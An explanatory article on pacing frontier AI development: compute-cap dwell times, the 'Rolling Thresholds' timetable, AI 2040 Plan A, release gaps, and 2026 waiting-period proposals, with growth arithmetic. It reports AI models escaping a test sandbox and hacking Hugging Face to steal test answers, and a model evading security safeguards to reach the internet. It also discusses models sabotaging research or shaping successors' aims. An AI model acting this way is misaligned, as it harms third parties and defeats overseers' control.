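# Minimum holding periods between compute steps in frontier AI training

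## What is a minimum dwell time, and why is it being discussed?

A minimum dwell time is the shortest period that developers of advanced AI must stay at one limit on the size of training runs before the limit may rise. It is part of a wider debate about pacing, which means deliberately governing how fast the most capable AI systems (often called frontier systems) advance, short of a permanent stop. A dwell time is one way to decide how soon larger models may follow if governments or companies resume frontier training after a halt, or agree to slow it down. They would also have to decide how large the next models may be.

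### Training compute

Developers train a large AI model by feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers, over and over, on thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 probably took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. The data-centre campuses already under discussion for 2030, at 1 to 5 gigawatts each, would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 500 to 15,000 times as much.

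Over the past decade, models trained with more compute have generally done better across a wide range of tasks, regularly enough that developers could predict some of the improvement before training began. A regulator can also work out training compute in advance from the number of chips and the time they will run, but cannot test a model's abilities before the model exists. Training compute has therefore served as a rough stand-in for capability. Researchers keep finding methods that achieve the same capability with less compute (algorithmic progress), so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Developers also gain capability by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which training compute does not measure.

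### An invented ladder

A compute cap is the largest amount of training compute that a rule allows for one model at a given time, and a compute step is one permitted increase in that cap. In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, frontier training has halted and governments let it resume on 1 January of Year 1 with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Each step triples the cap, and each level has a dwell time of twelve months.

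| Level | Compute cap | Multiple of GPT-4's training compute | Earliest opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 50 | 1 January, Year 1 |
| 2 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 150 | 1 January, Year 2 |
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 450 | 1 January, Year 3 |

A developer starts training at level 1 on the first permitted day, finishes on 1 April, spends a month on tests and releases the model on 1 May. The eight months left before level 2 can open are the observation period, the part of the dwell time when the newest models are in public use and people are watching them. If training had taken six months, the release would have moved to 1 August, leaving an observation period of only five months in the same one-year dwell time. It therefore matters a great deal whether a rule counts the dwell time from the day the cap rises, as here, or from the day the first model at the new level comes into use.

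A waiting period, by contrast, is the minimum time between finishing a model and putting it to a specified use, such as helping to build its successor. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted a 14-day period of this kind in November 2026. On the ladder, a 14-day rule would bar the use of the model finished on 1 April in research on new models until 15 April, but it would not change the cap. If this were the only rule, the developer could start training a model three times as large on 2 April, as long as the finished model wasn't used to help build it. Under a dwell time alone, the developer could use the finished model to work on its successor the same afternoon, provided that the successor stayed within 10²⁷ FLOP.

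People often confuse the two rules because both impose delays and both can follow from worry about the same model. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in mid-2026 American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and American officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted finished models but did not limit the compute that either company could spend on the next one.

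A gate is a decision, based on evidence, about whether the next step may begin. If the ladder had gates but no dwell times, the developer could bring its test results to the regulator on 2 May, the day after release, and level 2 could open that week. With only dwell times, level 2 would open on 1 January of Year 2 whatever had happened, as under a fixed yearly timetable. If the ladder had both, the regulator could not consider the question before 1 January and could still refuse then. The reason to add a dwell time to a gate is that some of the evidence does not exist on 2 May, however good the tests are.

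### What the time is meant to yield

Supporters of a hold expect three things from it: experience of real use, incident data and independent research.

The argument from experience is older than the pacing debate. OpenAI made it in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement on artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans). The company wrote that it wanted to release successively more powerful systems and learn from operating them. It argued that a gradual transition lets people see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves and gives governments time to regulate. OpenAI used this reasoning to support frequent releases and did not mention holding at any level. The same reasoning supports a dwell time only if each level needs more time than competing companies would give it voluntarily.

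Incident data means records of what went wrong, including problems nobody had thought to test for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. By Nolan's account, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Each company had part of the information, and combining it took time. Because the incident happened during an internal evaluation, an observation period that counted only public use would have missed it.

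Independent research needs a finished model to work on. Outside scientists have to get access to it, design and run experiments, and check one another's results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work.

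### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI also wrote in its 2023 statement that the leading developers might one day need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Such a limit is looser than a ladder of compute steps with a minimum holding period at each one. For example, a cap that rose by 0.3 per cent a day would limit growth, but it would triple in a year without setting any level at which all developers had to pause and review.

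Weeks later, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 March, quoted OpenAI's sentence and added, "We agree. That point is now." The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits. The six-month minimum applied to a single pause, and the signatories proposed no limit in FLOP and no schedule for later models.

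Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense then because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment (whether a system's aims match its developers' intentions) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious objection to holding at a compute level too early, and it implies that a hold's value depends on what the models at that level can already do.

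Political interest faded in the following years. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, recounts how the US government came to oppose state regulation of frontier AI, while international meetings turned from safety to investment and adoption. Events in 2026 revived interest, at least inside the industry, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists the main ones. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June it called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. The Hugging Face disclosure followed on 21 July.

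A week later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They do not ask anyone to slow down now, or specify a compute cap, an interval or a condition for using the tools. Such tools might enforce a dwell time, but the statement does not endorse one.

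The list of names drew as much notice as the text. It opened with 1,224 employees and had grown to 1,324 when the programmer Willison wrote about it. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. One early tally found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, together about 4 per cent of the three workforces based on LinkedIn headcounts. Thezvi noted that SpaceX, which includes the developer xAI, was conspicuously absent.

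Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI said that the acceleration might one day be so great that the world would need to pace it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped with the wording. Altman also gave a reason for a hold in a podcast released around the same time. Axios quoted him as saying that the industry might have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Hardening includes work such as repairing vulnerable software before attackers reach it. This work takes time outside the laboratories, which a gate based only on tests of the model would not provide.

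The signatories disagree about almost everything except the request itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would rather the laboratories designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. One OpenAI employee who signed promised to resist "endless unachievable gates to proceed". A rule with a fixed end date would partly address that fear. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the text understated the danger and doubted that security measures or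 oversight could contain self-improving machines.

In the months that followed, the word "pacing" did not acquire an agreed meaning either. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. The definition does not mention compute. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), issued in September by the sponsors of such laws in New York, Illinois and California, urged the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, but left its content to the companies. In November, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) observed that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice, and warned that policymakers would otherwise turn to a flawed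 version.

By the end of November the two companies' leaders had moved towards gates, which make further progress conditional on safety. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal does lack a minimum time between thresholds, so a developer with a convincing safety case could pass two in a month. Amodei had earlier floated a limit on the compute that companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers to have a qualified agency block models that reach capability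 thresholds without matching safety and security, because that rewards making models safer.

### The law as of December 2026

No law or treaty appears to impose a dwell time between compute levels. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to determine which models are subject to duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but neither sets a maximum amount of compute.

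Several bills before the US Congress would go further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry. A permanent ban would leave no next step for a dwell time to delay. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, surveys three other proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, deals directly with pacing. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, to set bounds on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is such an input, so the agency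 could presumably use this power to set a stepped cap with dwell times. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

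## How would a fixed timetable of compute steps work?

An agency with the power to set a stepped cap would still need a schedule for raising it. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, probably offers the fullest one so far. It proposes that a regulator raise the limit on training runs for all frontier companies on the same scheduled dates, to keep most of the benefits of competition while giving researchers time to think.

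### The regulator's year

Before training a model, each company files a plan describing how it expects the model to behave and what would make it halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the cap, and companies with plans on file may start training up to the new size. The author leaves open whether to measure size in FLOP or in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Companies have until 30 June to submit their finished models. The regulator treats all models submitted by then as arriving together, and takes later ones in order of arrival. It then has six months for evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities and behaviour. The author suggests keeping some of the tests secret and letting outsiders, including rival companies, try to provoke unsafe behaviour. A company that had fixed a fault in its own model could then show that a competitor's model still had it.

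On 31 December the regulator approves for commercial use every model that behaved as expected and showed no sign of misalignment, deception or other unsafe behaviour. Customers can then use the approved models with few restrictions. For the next year, alignment researchers can also use them to test theories and develop new evaluations. If no model of the new size passes, the next increase in compute is postponed until one does.

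Once a model size is two or three generations behind the frontier, anyone may train a model of that size without oversight. If each step tripled the cap, this would exempt runs of up to a ninth or a twenty-seventh of the current cap. The author sees this as a safeguard against an unfair regulator, because it could at worst delay a company. That is true if one company fails and others pass, but if every company fails, the cap stays where it is and the rejected size never falls two generations behind. One commenter expected the regulator to end up imposing an unlimited pause, since models close to superintelligence would always be at least somewhat dangerous.

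### Why a common deadline discourages rushing

Suppose company A cuts its safety checks and finishes training at the end of February, while company B works carefully and finishes on 29 June. Without the calendar, A could start selling four months before B. Under the calendar, neither can sell before 31 December, so A gains no market advantage. The author also expects the scheme to reward understanding over trial and error, because a company that can predict its model's behaviour is less likely to depart from the plan it filed.

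Companies would still be under some pressure to hurry. A company whose run is behind schedule in mid-June has a strong reason to skip checks, because a model that arrives on 1 July joins a queue. The plan also controls sales but not internal deployment, so Company A can use its finished model internally from March. A would still benefit from finishing early if that model speeds up its research.

The same gap weakens the author's explanation of why companies would comply. The author argues that frontier runs are so expensive that no company would pay for one if it could not sell the product in the United States, much as drug makers abandon drugs that American regulators would not approve. But a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research would lose less if it could not sell it there.

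### How much use comes before the next run?

The post is unclear about whether the cap rises again the day after approval or only after the researchers' year of access. Several details point to a rise every January. The calendar runs from 1 January to 31 December, and the only condition the author sets for the next rise is that some model has passed. When a reader assumed in the comments that the cap would rise each year, the author replied without correcting them. But the author also wants to prevent training runs of the next size until alignment researchers "have had time to study" the current one. If that means the full year of access, the cap can rise only every second January.

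| | Cap rises every January | Cap rises every second January |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the first size | 31 December, Year 1 | 31 December, Year 1 |
| Training starts at the next size | 1 January, Year 2 | 1 January, Year 3 |
| Public use of the first size before that training starts | None | 12 months |
| Public use of the first size before the next size goes on sale | 12 months | 24 months |

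The yearly version is the more likely reading of "Rolling Thresholds". Under it, training and testing before release take up the whole year, so the regulator can't observe any public use before the next training run starts. The invented ladder described earlier also had a twelve-month dwell time, but its developer released the model on 1 May, which left eight months of observation.

The researchers' year of access would then coincide with the training and testing of the next size of model. By July of Year 2 they would have had six months with the approved models, so their new evaluations could help the regulator decide whether to let companies sell the larger models, but would come too late to inform the decision to train them. The timing matters because some problems appear before release, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The author concedes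 that the plan does not directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training.

### Step size and interval

The post gives dates for the cap's rises but not their size, and the author lists the pace of the calendar among the questions still to settle. A timetable without a step size does not slow anything, because average growth depends on both the size of the steps and the time between them. If the cap rises by a factor of k every T years, it grows on average by a factor of k^(1/T) a year. Tripling every year therefore gives a factor of 3 a year, doubling every six months gives 2^(1/0.5) = 4, and tripling every nine months gives 3^(1/0.75), or about 4.3.

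Without a cap, training compute for notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, although the results table for the same analysis gives 4.7, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

| Schedule or trend | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
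|---|---|---|
| Tripling every 12 months | 3 times | 27 times |
| Doubling every 6 months | 4 times | 64 times |
| Tripling every 9 months | 4.3 times | 81 times |
| Measured trend, notable models since 2010 | 4.4 times | 85 times |
| Measured trend, frontier language models since 2020 | 5 times | 125 times |

A rule that held each compute level for nine months and then allowed a tripling would have permitted almost exactly the growth in training compute that has occurred since 2010. The more recent trend is fivefold growth a year, so tripling steps would slow it only if each hold lasted longer than about eight months (log 3 divided by log 5 is 0.68 of a year).

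Even a very long hold can leave growth unchanged if the step is large enough. A cap that rose 25-fold every two years would still let compute grow an average of 5 times a year. In practice, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 68 times as much training compute as GPT-3 had almost three years earlier, by Epoch AI's estimates, which is an average of roughly 4.5 times a year.

Once regulators have chosen a growth rate, they can achieve it with short holds and small steps or with long holds and large steps. A cap that triples each year on average could rise 1.7-fold every six months or ninefold every two years. A longer hold leaves more time to observe the models at each level, but the models at the next level will differ more from them.

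### Raising the cap smoothly

A reader of "Rolling Thresholds" asked why the cap should rise in yearly jumps when the regulator could raise it smoothly, or by a little every week or month. The reader thought the plan's important feature was a fixed interval for training and evaluation, which stops companies from rushing, and that each model could have this interval on its own dates.

The author had not considered the idea but saw some merit in it. The whole plan assumes that tests designed on one size of model still work on the next, and a smooth rise in compute would make the gap between sizes smaller. But the author also thought that companies would rush to finish training to launch a model before it was out of date, and that the regulator could no longer evaluate competing models side by side.

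Whether companies have a reason to rush training depends on how regulators write the rule. If the cap triples smoothly over a year, a company that trains at the limit for six months will finish when its rivals are already allowed to start runs 1.7 times as large, so it benefits from being quick. If every model could be sold only a full year after its training began, as the reader's fixed interval implies, a faster run would not bring the launch forward. The loss of side-by-side evaluation is harder to avoid. Companies would be less able to expose faults in one another's models if those models came up for approval months apart and differed in size.

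A smooth rise would also not bring new models closer in size to models with a long record of use. Suppose again that the cap triples each year and every model takes a year from the start of training to sale. By the time a model has been on sale for a year, two years have passed since its training began, and companies may start runs nine times as large. The ratio is the same whether the cap rose in two jumps or in a hundred small steps. Regulators could reduce this ratio only by slowing the growth of the cap or letting models into use sooner.

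### Where the clock starts

The dwell time in the invented ladder began on the day the cap rose and companies could start training, so the ladder had a start-to-start clock. With a finish-to-start clock, the dwell time begins only when the first model at the new level is finished or comes into use.

Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a company that started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake one in the middle of a longer run. On current trends, frontier developers would reach that length in about 2027. The table applies this to a timetable with a twelve-month dwell time and steps that each triple compute, leaving out the time needed for tests.

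| Length of training run | Start-to-start: time left after training | Start-to-start: growth per year | Finish-to-start: time left after training | Finish-to-start: growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 3 times | 12 months | 2.4 times |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 times | 12 months | 2.1 times |
| 9 months | 3 months | 3 times | 12 months | 1.9 times |

A finish-to-start clock protects the time for observation, but it again rewards companies for rushing. Each month a company cuts from its training run brings the next step a month closer, and if one clock applies to the whole industry, the fastest company determines when all of them can take that step. Regulators could avoid this by combining the two clocks, for example by keeping the next level closed until at least eighteen months after the last rise and at least twelve months after the first release. Releasing a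 model less than six months after the rise would then not bring the next step any closer.

"Rolling Thresholds" uses a start-to-start clock with a fixed deadline. A nine-month run that began on 1 January would miss the June deadline by three months. Doing the same arithmetic in six months would take about one and a half times as many chips, so the timetable would favour companies that already have the most.

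### Release gaps that lengthen

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a 2026 forum post by nelsondp, suggests slowing releases instead of training. AI companies would agree on a minimum time that each must wait between its own frontier releases, meaning first public deployments of models above an agreed level of capability or compute. Minor updates would not count. Companies would delay their next release by two weeks, and the minimum gap would grow by another two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. They would use the extra time for outside testing and for publishing summaries of each model's risks.

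The post puts the current pace at one frontier release every four to six weeks. If a company started from six weeks and added two each time, its next gaps would be 8, 10 and 12 weeks, and it would reach the lower ceiling after 30 weeks. Completing the first 24-week gap would take nine releases and 144 weeks, almost three years.

Nelsondp's case for the timetable is mostly political. No company gives up much at any one step. Compliance is also easier to check than with a cap on compute, because everyone can see when a model comes out. If an outsider refuses to take part, the companies can shorten the gaps again. Nelsondp compares this with nuclear arms control, in which rivals accepted gradual limits more readily than sudden ones. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its main limits. Chinese developers might agree because they are already months behind,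 so a few more weeks would matter relatively little to them.

The proposal does not limit the size of the models companies train between releases or how they use them internally. Even at the 24-week ceiling, a company could keep up with fivefold annual growth in compute if each release used about 2.1 times as much as the last. The public would have more time with each model, and outside testers more time before each release, but the largest models inside the companies could grow as fast as before.

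### The long hold in "Plan A"

The longest schedule comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its July 2026 scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor reported that the group was calling for a temporary pause so that the industry could build safeguards.

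In the opening steps of *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training runs while governments negotiate. Training resumes under a regime of "Total Research Transparency", in which frontier companies must publish their algorithms and provide access to their models.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes the later stages. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. In the scenario, this hold lasts until around 2040, while very large numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres. The date is only a guess at when that work will succeed.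 According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan allows the hold to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the hold ends with what the report calls a gate.

This hold has a similar purpose to a dwell time. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors wrote that many people would have access to roughly human-level systems for many years and would, with luck, make progress on problems that the plan leaves open. But the two countries would hold capability steady while total computing power kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that it would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, which would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous.

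A ceiling on capability is also harder to administer. "Rolling Thresholds" uses compute partly because regulators can measure it, and expresses doubt that they could recognise an important new algorithm.

Alexander also explains why the group does not want to go more slowly. Treaties tend to break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander assumes that China could hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips from inspectors, and the group calculates that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough. In the meantime, chips and algorithms would improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous system, and inspectors could not find every set of computers that large. On this view, governments have a decade or two at most.

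That limit applies to a whole ladder of steps, however long each hold is. On the invented ladder, which starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, five triplings would bring the cap to 2.4 × 10²⁹, near the top of the range that Epoch AI thought the data-centre campuses planned for 2030 could support. This would take five years with yearly steps and ten with a step every two years, and ten years could use up all the time that Alexander thinks a treaty can be relied on to last. Regulators who accept this argument cannot give every level a long hold, and would have to decide where one matters most.

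Plan A puts its long hold near the top. The group also describes an alternative, Plan S, in which the world first stops making frontier AI more capable, takes several years to think, and then resumes. The group considers Plan S better if the treaty would be stable and more capable systems would either add little to safety research or add more danger than help. They prefer Plan A because they think a long early stop would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and they expect more capable systems to do much of the safety work.

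No written rule sets the ceiling's pace or its stopping point. A critic makes this the main objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which points out that the scenario details how to inspect and destroy chips but has no procedure for deciding what the two countries may do with them. In a 2031 episode, Chinese and American regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until they agree to ban it. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy on such terms. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design, but that even this arrangement would be better than none. "Rolling Thresholds" provides more structure, with a calendar for decisions and a regulator to make them. It lists several options for international use, from national regulators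 that defer to the American one to a single regulator for several countries. Its author thinks such coordination is hard in general but is relatively optimistic about this plan, partly because few countries outside the United States have shown interest in training runs that push the frontier.

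## How do the waiting periods proposed in 2026 work, and how much would they slow development?

The waiting periods proposed in the second half of 2026 restrict what a company may do with a model once it exists, especially whether the model may help with research on its successor. Unlike "Rolling Thresholds" and Plan A, they don't limit what companies may build. Training compute could therefore keep growing as fast as chips and money allowed, while research on making better use of it slowed down.

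These rules respond to the worry that each new model speeds up AI research and so brings the next one sooner. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

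### Research with nine-month-old models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, proposed the longest wait. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set out several ways for the US government to slow the country's frontier AI companies. Under one, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. Nine months is the group's best guess. A more complicated version would ignore training dates and exclude any model that scores above a set level on a general index of capability.

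Auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. One hard case would be an engineer asking the newest model to speed up code that the company uses both to serve customers and to train its next system. The group would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily.

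Besides slowing research, the rule would keep the newest model out of a position where it could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its aims. It would also probably let the public use models before the company's own researchers could, which reverses the usual order. The group thinks this would help society respond. They expect the rule to have its largest effect if AI speeds up research very quickly, so someone who doubts that this will happen would lose little by accepting the rule.

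### A wait that starts with a filed fingerprint

On 11 November, Anna Wang (2026), writing in a personal capacity, developed the idea into a procedure in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It applies to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Before using a checkpoint internally for anything but safety testing, a developer would have to file its hash with an auditor and wait X calendar days. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, or parameters. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a company could not file an early checkpoint and then use a later, better one in its place when the wait ended.

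Wang would start X at 10 days and perhaps raise it to 90. She expects more capable models to have problems that short tests are more likely to miss, such as those that arise when many copies work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model keeps memories between tasks.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not escape the rule through a long series of small improvements. Models below a fixed level of ability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. Wang gives the example of a developer whose model is already causing damage and who has just trained a patched version that could counter it.

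Continuing to train a checkpoint does not count as using it, so the training run can continue during the wait. Wang rejected a stricter rule that would also block the training of the next checkpoint, for two reasons. Developers would take out fewer checkpoints for testing if each one held up the run. A delay in training would also create an overhang, because researchers would keep improving their methods and could apply all the improvements at once when training resumed. Her first objection concerns waits within a training run, so it has little force against a year-long hold between compute levels, but the overhang would be a problem for such a hold too.

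Wang's rule blocks more than the nine-month rule does, since the company could not use the new model internally for any ordinary work, including work unrelated to AI research. That should make the rule easier to enforce, because an auditor would need to know only whether the model was running outside its safety tests, not the purpose of each session. Each day of waiting would burden the company more, which may be why Wang starts with so few days.

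### Amodei's 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14

Amodei (2026), the head of a frontier company, took up the idea on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei regards self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic and other companies have for years used AI to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code for filtering data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other end, a model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. AI cannot do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon and that any company would be unwise to allow it.

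A law therefore has to draw a line somewhere between the two, and Amodei proposes doing so with a waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's passage in full. According to Parekh, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. With a waiting period, nobody has to define how much automation is too much. Regulators would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable, and unlike Wang's proposal, the passage doesn't specify what to compare a new model with.

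Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the model can't be used for research aimed at making future models more capable, but safety and security work can go ahead. Parekh notes that Amodei calls this and the company's other voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei has also said the wait may get longer.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep up in the race. Amodei concedes that 14 days is much shorter, but he argues that even a limited delay prevents "the tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model starts improving the next one immediately (quoted in Reece, *Today's AI safety posts*, 2026). The delay also gives people more time to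 study the model before it contributes to its successor. Reece, a software developer, agrees that two weeks would be enough to stop a runaway loop that nobody reviews.

In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Unlike the 14-day wait, this measure delays the start of a training run, so it resembles a hold on training compute for one company and a few weeks, though without a cap. It also has something like a gate at the end, because Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that he called six weeks "very substantial" for American companies that are rarely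 more than a few months apart.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models, in September, but did so after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI does not appear to have adopted or proposed a waiting period. Reece describes the difference between the companies as one between how fast AI advances and how much smarter than people it may become. OpenAI has, however, begun to share its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A common measure of that kind could help a regulator decide which models are capable enough for a waiting period to apply.

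### Why a 60-day wait gains about four months

Two days after Amodei's essay, Gould and Bostock (2026) published *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which estimates how much the rule would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They used the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. In this takeoff model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best AI model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest.

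A much simpler calculation, with made-up numbers, shows why the total delay can exceed the wait and still be small. Suppose each new model takes as much research as people could do in 12 months without AI. Model 1 is already in use and makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI. Model 2 would make it four times as fast, model 3 eight times and model 4 sixteen times.

| Time to build | No wait | Two-month wait | Nine-month wait |
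|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Model 3 | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Model 4 | 1.5 months | 2.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Model 5 | 0.75 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Total | 11.25 months | 14 months | 19.5 months |

With a two-month wait, the company has to keep using model 1 for two months after it finishes model 2. In that time it completes four of the 12 months' worth of research that model 3 requires. Model 2 then becomes available, and the company does the remaining eight months' worth in two months. Model 3 therefore takes four months instead of three, so the two-month wait delays it by one month.

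If research runs at speed s₁ with the old model and s₂ with the new one, a wait of length w delays development by w × (1 − s₁/s₂), provided that the company does not finish the next model before the wait ends. When each model doubles the speed of research, the delay is half the wait. If the new model made research only 10 per cent faster, a two-month wait would delay development by between five and six days.

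The losses add up because every new model has to wait. In the example, the company has lost 2.75 months by the time it finishes model 5. It would have lost six months if it had stopped all research during each wait. The two-month wait also affects later models more. It makes model 3 take a third longer to build and model 5 twice as long, which fits the AI Futures Project's expectation that such rules matter most when AI is speeding up research quickly.

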